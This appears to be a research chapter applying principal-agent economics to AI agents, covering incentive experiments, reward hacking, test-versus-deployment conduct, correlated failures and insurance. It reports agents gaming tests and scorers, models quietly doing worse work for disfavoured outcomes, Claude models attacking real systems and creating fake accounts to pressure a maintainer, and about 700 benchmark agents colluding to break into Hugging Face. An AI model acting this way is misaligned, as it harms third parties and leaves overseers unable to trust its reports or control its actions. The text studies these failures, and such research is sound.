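In the laboratory, pay predicted agents' behavior best when it rewarded the action the principal wanted. Under Hoppe and Schmitz's incentive-compatible contracts, 84% of agents chose high effort without messages and 93% with them. The rate varied much more when agents had no financial reason to choose high effort, which always cost them 4. It was 6% among pairs who negotiated a wage without talking, 44% among Charness and Dufwenberg's agents with a fixed wage of 14, and 79% among agents who had made a promise. Some of this variation reflects differences in the wage, the participants and the procedure. A principal who knew only that pay did not depend on the result could hardly have predicted the rate.

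In the original bonus example, a principal who offers a bonus of 50 keeps an average of 56 from an agent who works and 28 from one who does not. If 11% of agents ignored the incentive, as in the laboratory, she would keep about 53 on average. Offering no bonus leaves her 48, so she does better with the bonus as long as fewer than two in seven agents ignore it.

She could instead pay a flat wage of 20 and rely on the agent's honesty. An honest agent would leave her with 76 because he takes no agency rent, and a dishonest one would leave her with 28. If 79% of agents were honest, she would keep 66 on average, which is more than the bonus could earn her. She would keep 49 if 44% were honest, and 31 if 6% were. An honest agent on a flat wage is worth more to her than an agent on the bonus, but she cannot learn from her pay schedule how many agents are honest.

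## Do AI agents respond to incentives and do the task they were given?

Unlike the people in those experiments, a language model can't spend what it earns, so researchers usually promise it a reward in its instructions and check whether its work improves. The agent in these experiments is the model, not its provider.

The early experiments did not include a reward. In *Of Models and Tin Men*, Phelps and Ranson (2023) had two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, act as shopping assistants with two principals. In one scenario, a customer preferred an electric car, but the assistant also represented an oil company and had instructions to care about the company's profits. They varied who would read the assistant's explanation of its choice. Depending on the settings, GPT-3.5 bought the petrol car in 62% to 77% of runs when the oil company would read the explanation, and in at most 9% when it would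 not. GPT-4 bought the petrol car in nearly every run, whoever would read the explanation.

GPT-3.5 appears here to serve whichever principal is watching, but the note about the reader may have indicated whose wishes counted. Phelps and Ranson suggested that incentives might help and left testing this to later studies. In *From Social Brains to Agent Societies*, Phelps later described blockchain platforms that pay AI agents in digital tokens. He notes that the money mostly reaches the agent's operator or designer, so the payments are incentives for a company or a person, and the model may never respond to them.

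### Promises of money

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, promised five older models, including GPT-4o, a reward of $1,000 for completing a task. The models then rated their own motivation higher and chose that task over another more often. The promise had a mixed effect on their work, and the effect varied by model. All five did worse work when told that a task was meaningless or hopeless.

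In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) found that promising to pay AI models had no effect on their accuracy. They gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and counting the zeros in a table. The models answered 68.1% correctly when the instructions ruled out payment and 68.6% when they promised $0.50 for each correct answer. With 3,680 answers behind each figure, the margin of error on the difference is about two percentage points if the answers were independent, so the promise can't have had much effect. The models also had room to improve, since they solved only a quarter of the Sudoku puzzles.

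A promise in a prompt may be a poor test of incentives, however, because nobody pays the money and the model may have no use for it. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* sets three conditions for a real incentive:

- The principal can set it, and the agent can observe it before acting.
- It depends on a result that somebody has verified, since an agent paid on its own word can simply claim success.
- It changes what the agent can do or what it receives.

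A bonus promised only in a prompt meets none of the three conditions, but a larger computing budget, more memory or wider permissions could meet them all if the software that runs the agent granted these rewards after its success was verified.

The paper measures the response to such a reward by its elasticity, the percentage change in the principal's return for each 1% change in the reward. The return is the value of successful work divided by its cost. In a simulation, raising the bonus rate by half increased the return by only 1.7%, an elasticity close to zero. Cutting the agent's permissions by 73% reduced the return by 75%, an elasticity of about 1.

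These values describe a simulated agent programmed to respond to rewards, so they are not evidence about real models. The measure also mixes motivation with ability. An agent without permission to send email will fail at tasks that require email, regardless of how it responds to rewards, and its permissions will still have a high elasticity.

The paper also reports 240 runs with two real models, covering 60 office tasks under each of four arrangements. Under the basic arrangement, telling the model that its bonus and continued employment depended on success changed the number of correct answers from 54 to 52, a difference that chance easily explains. Sending the more valuable tasks to a stronger model with a larger thinking budget, and allowing one retry after any failure, raised the number to 60 at 4.8 times the cost.

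Only the 15 scheduling tasks left room for improvement, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect of the promised bonus. The extra computation did not meet the paper's second condition for an incentive, because it depended on the task's value and no model earned it through earlier results. The runs therefore show that better resources improve work, but not whether a model would work harder to get them.

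### Something a model might work for

If a model has no preference for money, a principal could look for something it does prefer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the right to own property. They looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. In the largest models the rate was below 1%, and more capable models generally had more coherent preferences.

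Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, doubt that such answers reveal stable values. They gave five models survey questions and changed only the order of the options or whether the model had to reply with a number or in words. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between countries' populations. When they repeated part of Mazeika and colleagues' work and let a model say it was indifferent, the main findings did not replicate.

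The two results conflict less than they seem to. Mazeika and colleagues asked about each pair in both orders and combined the answers, which cancels out a habit of picking whichever option comes first. A ranking can therefore be consistent on average even if single answers depend on the format. But a forced choice doesn't show how strong a preference is. A model that only slightly prefers the parrot but always picks it gives the same answers as one that would give up a great deal for it. A principal who wants to offer a parrot as a reward needs to know how much work the model would do for one, which a ranking doesn't measure.

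Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, came closer to measuring this by making 20 models start on the task they had chosen. One choice, for example, was between alphabetizing a list of words and alphabetizing a list twice as long. The models chose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors, and this difference was larger in more capable models. More capable models also made more coherent choices, as Mazeika and colleagues had found for stated preferences. The models also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The estimated effect implies that a model choosing between such a question and an otherwise similar one would pick the question with the unwelcome answer about one time in seven.

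In these choices, some models behave as if they disliked tedious work, which weakens the hope that a model, unlike an employee, can be free of any dislike of work. But a model that picks the shorter of two lists when a researcher offers both is not shirking, and it might sort the longer list just as carefully if it had to.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether such preferences can motivate better work. They first used Mazeika and colleagues' method to rank outcomes by each of seven models' preferences. The rankings correctly predicted 94% of further choices, so they were coherent. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a supposed competition. The researchers told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. The model had ranked this outcome high in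 some cases and low in others.

Other AI models judged the entries without knowing which was which. They preferred the one with the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is within the margin of error of 50%, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. An added passage stressing the importance of doing well had a much larger effect. Judges preferred the entries written with it 76.8% of the time, and the improvement was reliable in 25 of the 28 combinations.

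This comparison makes the finding that rewards had no effect much more convincing, because it shows that the models could do better and that the judges could detect the improvement. It also shows that a model can vary its effort, since Zhou and Ackerman's models wrote longer or more careful answers when instructed to. That counts against Belotti and colleagues' explanation of their own result, which is that a model has no effort to adjust because each request triggers a fixed computation. Belotti and colleagues also capped answers at 2,048 tokens, including any reasoning, which may have left their models little room for extra effort.

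The models did write worse entries when winning would fund something harmful. Judges preferred these entries to ones written for a competition with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman had already removed outright refusals, so these models accepted the task and did it somewhat worse. A principal would struggle to notice this in a single essay. *Value Leakage* (2026) also found that when a task leads to a donation, how long a model persists depends on who receives the money. A model's preferences may affect its persistence over many steps more than the quality of one short text.

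The evidence on promised rewards favours Kolt, who doubted that money would motivate a model, over economists who would predict a model's behaviour from its bonus. A principal would do better to spend the bonus money on computation, or to write clearer instructions.

Nobody has yet run the experiment that would settle whether models respond to a real incentive. The agents would need lasting memory and a reward they can use, such as computing time for tasks they have freely chosen before. One group would get this time only after verified success, and the other would get the same amount regardless. Both groups would have equal resources for the assigned work. If the agents succeeded about half the time, an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference in success rate would require roughly 1,600 tasks per group.

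### Doing the task or passing the test

A model that doesn't respond to a promised bonus may still try to score well, because its developers trained it by rewarding high scores. When a system scores well without doing the task, AI researchers call it reward hacking. Wang and Huang (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* that reward hacking is Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask problem, with the training score in place of the bonus.

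Wang and Huang divide the quality of a piece of work into parts. Each part has a true value to the principal, w, and each part that the evaluation covers also has a weight in the score, r. The model behaves as if the parts had these values:

- measured: λr + (1 − λ)w
- unmeasured: (1 − λ)w

The number λ, called the alignment gap, measures how much the score, rather than the principal's own objective, drives the model's behaviour.

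Suppose a programming task has two equally valuable parts, working code and readable code (w = r = 1), and the evaluation measures only whether the code works. The model has 100 units of effort to split between the two parts, and the quality of each part is the square root of the effort it gets.

| Alignment gap, λ | Effort on working code | Effort on readable code | Measured quality | Total quality |
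|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 0.1 | 55 | 45 | 7.43 | 14.12 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 8.94 | 13.42 |
| 0.9 | 99 | 1 | 9.95 | 10.95 |

A developer who watches only the measured quality sees steady improvement down the table, even though the total falls. Wang and Huang prove that some distortion is inevitable whenever the evaluation misses part of the quality and λ is above zero. The distortion can be small, though. At a gap of 0.1, the principal loses about a tenth of one percent. The proof also assumes a gap, so it cannot establish that a given model has one.

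They expect the problem to grow as models use more tools. Each tool needs checking, and so does each pair of tools that can interact. If every pair can interact, five tools give 15 things to check and 20 tools give 210. A developer who can make two checks per tool covers two-thirds of them with five tools and under a fifth with 20. How much this matters depends on the value of the unchecked combinations, many of which may matter very little.

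*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) provides some evidence that AI agents can respond to incentives without doing the intended task. It tests language models in small text-based worlds with a visible reward and a hidden safety objective. In several of these worlds, frontier models earned a high visible reward but failed the hidden objective, even without training on the task. Further training with the visible reward did not help smaller models, which settled on a rewarding strategy before they had found the safe one. In a test of whether an agent lets people interrupt it, one model's apparently safe behavior came from misunderstanding the environment.

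In many of these failures, the model does what it is rewarded for, as the contractor who neglected care did, so they are not deviations in the narrow sense. The fault lies at least partly with the person who wrote the reward.

To catch a deviation, a researcher has to state a rule and then put agents that follow it at a disadvantage. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) does this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Each agent gets a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expects a wrong answer, so every correct program fails that test. The instructions forbid the agent to tamper with the tests or to write code that treats the test inputs as special cases. But a submission is accepted only if it passes all the visible tests.

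An agent can pass an ordinary coding test through good work or a trick, and fail it through inability or bad luck. If the test is impossible to pass honestly, an agent that passes has almost certainly broken the rule. An honest agent can submit a correct program that fails and point out the faulty test in the note that accompanies each submission. The design therefore measures willingness to deviate without also measuring skill.

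False claims can be very rare when a check is certain. In the 240 runs of *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, the models claimed success 227 times and had succeeded 226 times. The tasks were short, a program could verify the answers, and the models had no part in the checking. By contrast, the independent evaluator METR found that the AI agents that broke into the Hugging Face platform in July 2026 seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their evaluation was scored. A principal can't assume that a rate of false claims measured in one of these settings will hold in the other.

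### Work that falls short

A principal who gets poor work also needs to know whether the model could have done better. The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. Against that standard, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

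The two leading models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so a principal who relied on the index would have missed a 17-point gap between them on this work. The measure diverged from value here, but that does not show that anyone gamed it, because an index that combines many benchmarks can rate two models equally even if one is much better at the particular work she needs.

Epoch's description of what went wrong in research tasks helps separate inability from deviation. The models struggled to pick out the key findings, which looks like a lack of judgment. They also reused existing ideas, which could have the same cause. Their reliance on first attempts is harder to classify, because a person who hands in a first draft may be unable to improve it or may not have bothered. In Zhou and Ackerman's study, an instruction to do well improved most models' writing, which suggests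 that some of this reliance is due to low effort.

Epoch also found that the models preferred their own output to better human work. A model with this bias can report in good faith that it has done a job well when it has not, and asking it to check its own work would not protect the principal.

Most of what Epoch saw therefore fits Kolt's view that incentives often address the wrong problem. The evidence from the text-based worlds supports Wang and Huang's claim about the direction of the distortion when a score leaves something out, but it doesn't show how much disappointing work in ordinary use comes from reward hacking.

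A single experiment could divide the loss among its causes. Researchers would give a model the same piece of real work in several versions, and experts would grade each result without knowing which version it came from. One version would add time and firm instructions to revise. If that raised the grade, the model had been holding back effort. Another would show the model a score that it could raise by improper means. If the score rose while the experts' grade fell, the model was pursuing the score instead of doing the work well. Poor results in every version would point to inability, although Bergemann and colleagues warn that a model could also be hiding its ability throughout.

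### Conduct in a test and conduct in use

All of this evidence comes from tests, but a principal wants to know what a model will do on her own work. Wang and Huang's proposed estimate of the alignment gap has the same problem. It compares a model's behaviour with and without evaluation, which requires observing the model while it acts as if nobody were evaluating it.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests in 2026. The testers had delegated attacks inside a simulation, and the models' instructions described the setting that way, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

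The agent's action differed from the contracted one, since nobody had asked for an attack on a real company. But the principal was also mistaken about the setting and had passed her mistake on to the agent. An agent that believes it is in a simulation can attack a real target without meaning to. Anthropic did not consider this a full excuse and judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

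The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, was able to test the excuse directly. In a cybersecurity test the institute ran in July 2026, with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. Anthropic, in its own assessment, called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

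The institute then replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The rate of attacks did not fall. The model therefore does not seem to have attacked out of ignorance that the target was a real outsider, unless it did not believe what it was told. It may not have, since a test designer could write the same sentence about an invented person. When the institute asked the model separately about such an attack, it often answered that attacking would be harmful.

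That last result matters to anyone who plans to question a model before using it, because the model's answers were a poor guide to its conduct. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wanted machines to predict condemnation and heed it. Mythos 5 could often predict condemnation, but it attacked anyway. Zhou and Ackerman found a similar gap between answers and conduct in a harmless setting, where a model's questionnaire choices had no detectable effect on how well it wrote.

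Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The improvement could be real, or the models could be behaving well because they recognised the test. Suppose a newer model attacks in 10 of 100 replays and mentions a test in 60. If all ten attacks fall among the 40 replays in which it doesn't mention a test, its attack rate in those replays is 25%, which is the more relevant figure for a principal whose ordinary work looks nothing like a test. If the attacks are spread evenly over all 100 replays, recognition makes no difference and 10% is the better figure for the replayed scenario. Counting mentions can't fully settle which explanation is right, because a model may recognise a test without saying so.

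A test can also make a model look worse than it would be in use. The models' task in these incidents was to attack, and the institute had switched off safeguards that a customer's model would normally have. A customer who asks for help with her accounts doesn't ask for an attack or switch off those safeguards. The incidents therefore support doubts that conduct in a test carries over to use, but they don't show how often a model would do something similar in her office.

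Researchers could adapt the experiment in which a fund-raising company secretly varied its checks on callers. With users' consent, they could replay real requests in sealed copies of the systems involved. They would first ask the model to tell the copies from the originals, and improve the copies until its guesses were no better than chance. They could then add or remove signs of monitoring and compare the model's conduct in the copies with complete records of its conduct on the real requests. If the two matched, a principal could use the copies to forecast behaviour on similar work. If the model's conduct changed with the signs of monitoring, she could use the size of the change to judge how far to discount a test that found no misconduct.

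## When is average behaviour a safe basis for reliance?

Suppose a principal knows from testing that each of her 1,000 AI agents fails on 2% of its tasks. If she gives each agent one task a day, she should expect 20 failures a day. Whether she can safely plan for 20 depends on whether the agents fail separately or together, and on how much damage the worst failure would do.

### A thousand agents with the same weakness

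Count a failure as 1 and a success as 0. With a failure rate of 2%, the variance of one agent's result, σ², is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. The correlation ρ measures how strongly two agents' failures coincide. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the agents always fail together. The total for n agents has a variance of nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the share that fails:

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

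Adding agents shrinks only the part of this expression divided by n. The table gives the standard deviation of the failure share, in percentage points.

| Number of agents | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.4 | 6.1 | 10.4 |
| 100 | 1.4 | 4.6 | 9.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.44 | 4.4 | 9.9 |

If failures are independent, 1,000 agents will produce about 11 to 29 failures on 19 days out of 20. If the correlation between failures is 0.1, the 1,000 agents are about as unpredictable as ten independent ones, and at 0.5 they are as unpredictable as two.

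A correlation of 0.5 can arise when there are about six failures on 98 days in 100 and about 713 on each of the other two. The average is still 20 a day, but no day is close to that. More than half of all 30-day periods contain no bad day, so after a month the principal would probably estimate a failure rate of 0.6%. If her staff can correct 50 failures a day, they have time to spare on ordinary days but leave more than 650 uncorrected on a bad one.

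### How often models make the same mistakes

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models to estimate unfamiliar quantities. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, so 30 answers were worth about 1.1 independent ones. When the answers came from different models, the correlation was 0.59, and 30 answers were worth about 1.65 independent ones.

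Larger models from different companies also share errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with a third expected by chance, and 42% of the time on another, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different developers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three leading companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

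Other results are more encouraging about mixing models. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of Claude and Gemini, although the average correlation among the eight other models it tested was 0.90. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that programs written by stronger models had failures less similar to those of other models' programs, but that programs from the same model still tended to fail on the same inputs. A principal therefore can't assume that a second provider's model will err independently of the first, but she has good reason to expect less independence from a second copy of the same model.

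All these figures come from models that answered the same questions. Agents that serve different customers face different questions, so their failures should usually coincide less. The correlation could rise suddenly if a faulty update reached every agent, or if many customers sent the same unusual request on the same day.

A principal who uses several models to check one another needs to know how often they all fail at once, and she can't work this out from the correlations between pairs. Suppose three models each fail half the time, and every pair is uncorrelated. All three fail together one time in eight if they are independent, but one time in four if the number of failures is always odd.

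Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 of the problems (5.2%), about two and a half times the rate that the pairwise correlations predicted. A vote among the models could not have produced the right answer to any of the 17. Some of the 17 could be errors in the answer key, which would look the same in the results. Because there are so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

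### Losses too rare to appear in a test

Suppose an agent earns the principal 40 on each task, but once in 10,000 tasks it deviates in a way that costs her 500,000. The expected loss from deviations is 50 per task, so on average she loses 10 per task by using the agent. If she tests it on 1,000 tasks, she has a 90% chance of seeing no deviation and concluding that it earns her 40 per task. If she sees one, she will estimate the loss from deviations at 500 per task or more, so no test of this length can give her an estimate close to 50.

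A clean test does limit how high the rate can be. An agent that deviated three times in 1,000 tasks would pass such a test only about 5% of the time, so she can be fairly confident that the true rate is lower. But even three deviations in 1,000 tasks would mean an expected loss of 1,500 per task. She would need about 37,000 clean tasks, all similar to her real work, to be equally confident that the agent is worth using. If she could cap the damage at 50,000, she would need only about 3,700.

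Even a correct average can be a poor guide if one loss would ruin the principal. Suppose the agent earned her 60 per task, leaving her 10 ahead on average after possible losses, and she started with reserves of 100,000. She would need about 6,700 tasks to build them up to 500,000, and there is a 49% chance that the deviation happens first. Carroll's guaranteed minimum profit doesn't protect her here, because it requires that outcomes never fall below zero.

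### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents deviated together. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a code, called a flag, to prove it succeeded. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) uses their messages and about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct what they did.

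The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets are impossible to break into in the intended way. Agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages for one another in a software store they all used. About 1,200 agents joined the main message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files in five days.

The agents soon worked out how to generate the flag for any task. OpenAI's scorer would have accepted it, but they had read the benchmark's paper and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. So they spent days trying to defeat a check that OpenAI was not running. In the inspection game, expecting a check makes an employee less willing to shirk, but here it led the agents into more serious misconduct.

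On July 11, one agent found a way to read files on the servers of Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part in the attack that followed. Among the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, participation rose rapidly from about 20% to over 90%. METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. They recognised that the attack was outside their task but thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and they were inclined to help their peers. Some agents had already risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others.

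About 95% of the agents were copies of a single research model, they had similar reasons to cheat, and they could talk to one another. METR's evidence can't separate the effects of these three conditions. But hundreds of agents changed what they were doing within hours of one agent's discovery, which suggests that communication mattered a great deal. A tester who ran the same agents one at a time would probably have seen many separate attempts to cheat and no sign that hundreds of them would join one attack. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, 2026) warn that failures can emerge from interactions between agents that no single organisation's controls can reach.

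METR's explanation of the motive is less certain than its count of the messages. The investigators had six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. Those agents made errors and ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack.

### When a common loss encourages more diversion

The damage to Hugging Face did nothing to lower the scores the agents were pursuing. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, builds a formal model of an economy in which this is generally true. Each firm puts an AI model, which Pinter calls a delegate, in charge of some computing capacity, A. The delegate uses part of it for the firm's work and diverts the rest, b, to raising a proxy score, for example by passing tests without delivering working software. It chooses b to maximise

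m·Π(A − b) + ψ log(1 + b/b₀)

Π is the firm's profit from the capacity left for useful work. The firm expects to keep a share m of that profit, where m is below 1 because a common loss might hit the whole economy. The weight ψ measures how much the delegate cares about the score, and b₀ determines how quickly further diversion loses its appeal.

The delegate stops diverting when the next unit of capacity would be worth as much to it in useful work as in raising the score. If π is the profit from one more unit of useful capacity, this means mπ = ψ/(b₀ + b), or

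b = ψ/(mπ) − b₀

In the simple case where π is constant at 0.5, ψ = 2 and b₀ = 1, m is 1 if there is no risk of a common loss, and the delegate diverts 2/0.5 − 1 = 3 units. If expected losses cut retained profit by a fifth, m is 0.8 and the delegate diverts 2/0.4 − 1 = 4 units.

Diversion also makes the common loss more likely. Suppose the loss would destroy half of all profit, and its probability follows Pinter's formula and reaches 40% when every delegate diverts 4 units. If every delegate diverted 3 units, the probability would be 32%. At that risk, each would prefer to divert about 3.8, which would raise the probability to 38% and the preferred diversion to 3.9. Diversion eventually settles at 4 units. A single firm's diversion barely changes the common risk, so its owner has little reason to consider this effect when she decides how much capacity to install.

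Market prices can restrain diversion. When delegates divert capacity, firms have less useful computing power for their employees to work with, so they want fewer employees and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful capacity more profitable. In the example, a rise in π from 0.5 to 0.625 would exactly offset the loss of a fifth of retained profit and return diversion to 3.

Prices and risk can settle into more than one stable balance. In one of Pinter's numerical examples, delegates in the same economy can end up diverting about 3% of their capacity or about 87%, depending on what they expect of one another. A principal who measured 3% would have an accurate average but could not tell from it that the economy could also settle at 87%.

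Pinter asked four AI models for plausible parameter values. Their central estimates imply that delegates divert 1% to 7% of capacity and that the common loss has a probability of at most 1.3%. In two of the models' more adverse scenarios, that probability was about 68% in one and 83% in the other. All these figures rest on the models' estimates, and nobody has measured the quantities in real firms.

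The restraint from prices also depends on the delegate caring about profit. A delegate that gave profit no weight would divert all its capacity, whatever happened to wages. Pinter suggests that a delegate might care about profit, for instance because the firm's revenue pays for its computation. Experiments so far give little support to that idea, since promising models money or a favoured outcome did not reliably improve their work.

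### Can insurers pool the losses?

Insurers need to know when an average is safe because they base premiums on expected losses but must pay for actual ones. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) estimates how much capital would cover an AI agent's recoverable financial losses in 99% of cases. For a single agent, the amount is $2,245. In a fleet of 256 independent agents, it falls to $153 per agent because their losses rarely coincide. If all 256 share one base model, it is $782 per agent, and enlarging the fleet would hardly reduce it. These figures are simulated, but the fivefold difference between the two fleets shows why an insurer needs to know which model its customers use.

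In 2026, insurers had mostly not priced these losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing cyber, professional and general liability policies carry most of the risk from AI agents, but their premiums do not reflect it. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a divided market in which most insurers' policies do not mention AI. By November, explicit exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). The chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

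Insurers may exclude a loss simply because they never charged for the risk, so an exclusion doesn't prove that they can't pool it. Trout and colleagues give stronger reasons to doubt that insurers can pool losses from AI agents. Three model providers account for more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could lead to claims from many customers at once. Loss records also go out of date quickly, because the length of task an agent can complete alone is doubling about every four months. But scarce data alone need not prevent insurers from covering rare disasters. As Trout and colleagues acknowledge, insurers priced commercial nuclear power accurately by the 1970s with very little loss data.

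Trout and colleagues also find that average behaviour may be improving while the worst losses grow. They estimate that incidents per unit of AI use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025. Over a similar period, the most serious cases went from a chatbot that invented a refund policy to lawsuits over deaths. If the average loss per incident rose more than fivefold, the expected loss per use increased. They consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions.

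The report forecasts that private insurers could offer billions of dollars of cover by 2030 if the industry shares data and agrees on standards. Its lead author works for an AI insurance company, so that forecast warrants some caution. The report is much less hopeful about catastrophes, forecasting limited private cover for those costing less than $50 billion and virtually none for larger ones. It also advises insurers to exclude losses that originate in a failure at the model provider. Under a policy with that exclusion, a principal could pool the risk of her agents' separate mistakes with other firms, but she would have to bear the loss herself if the model they all use failed.
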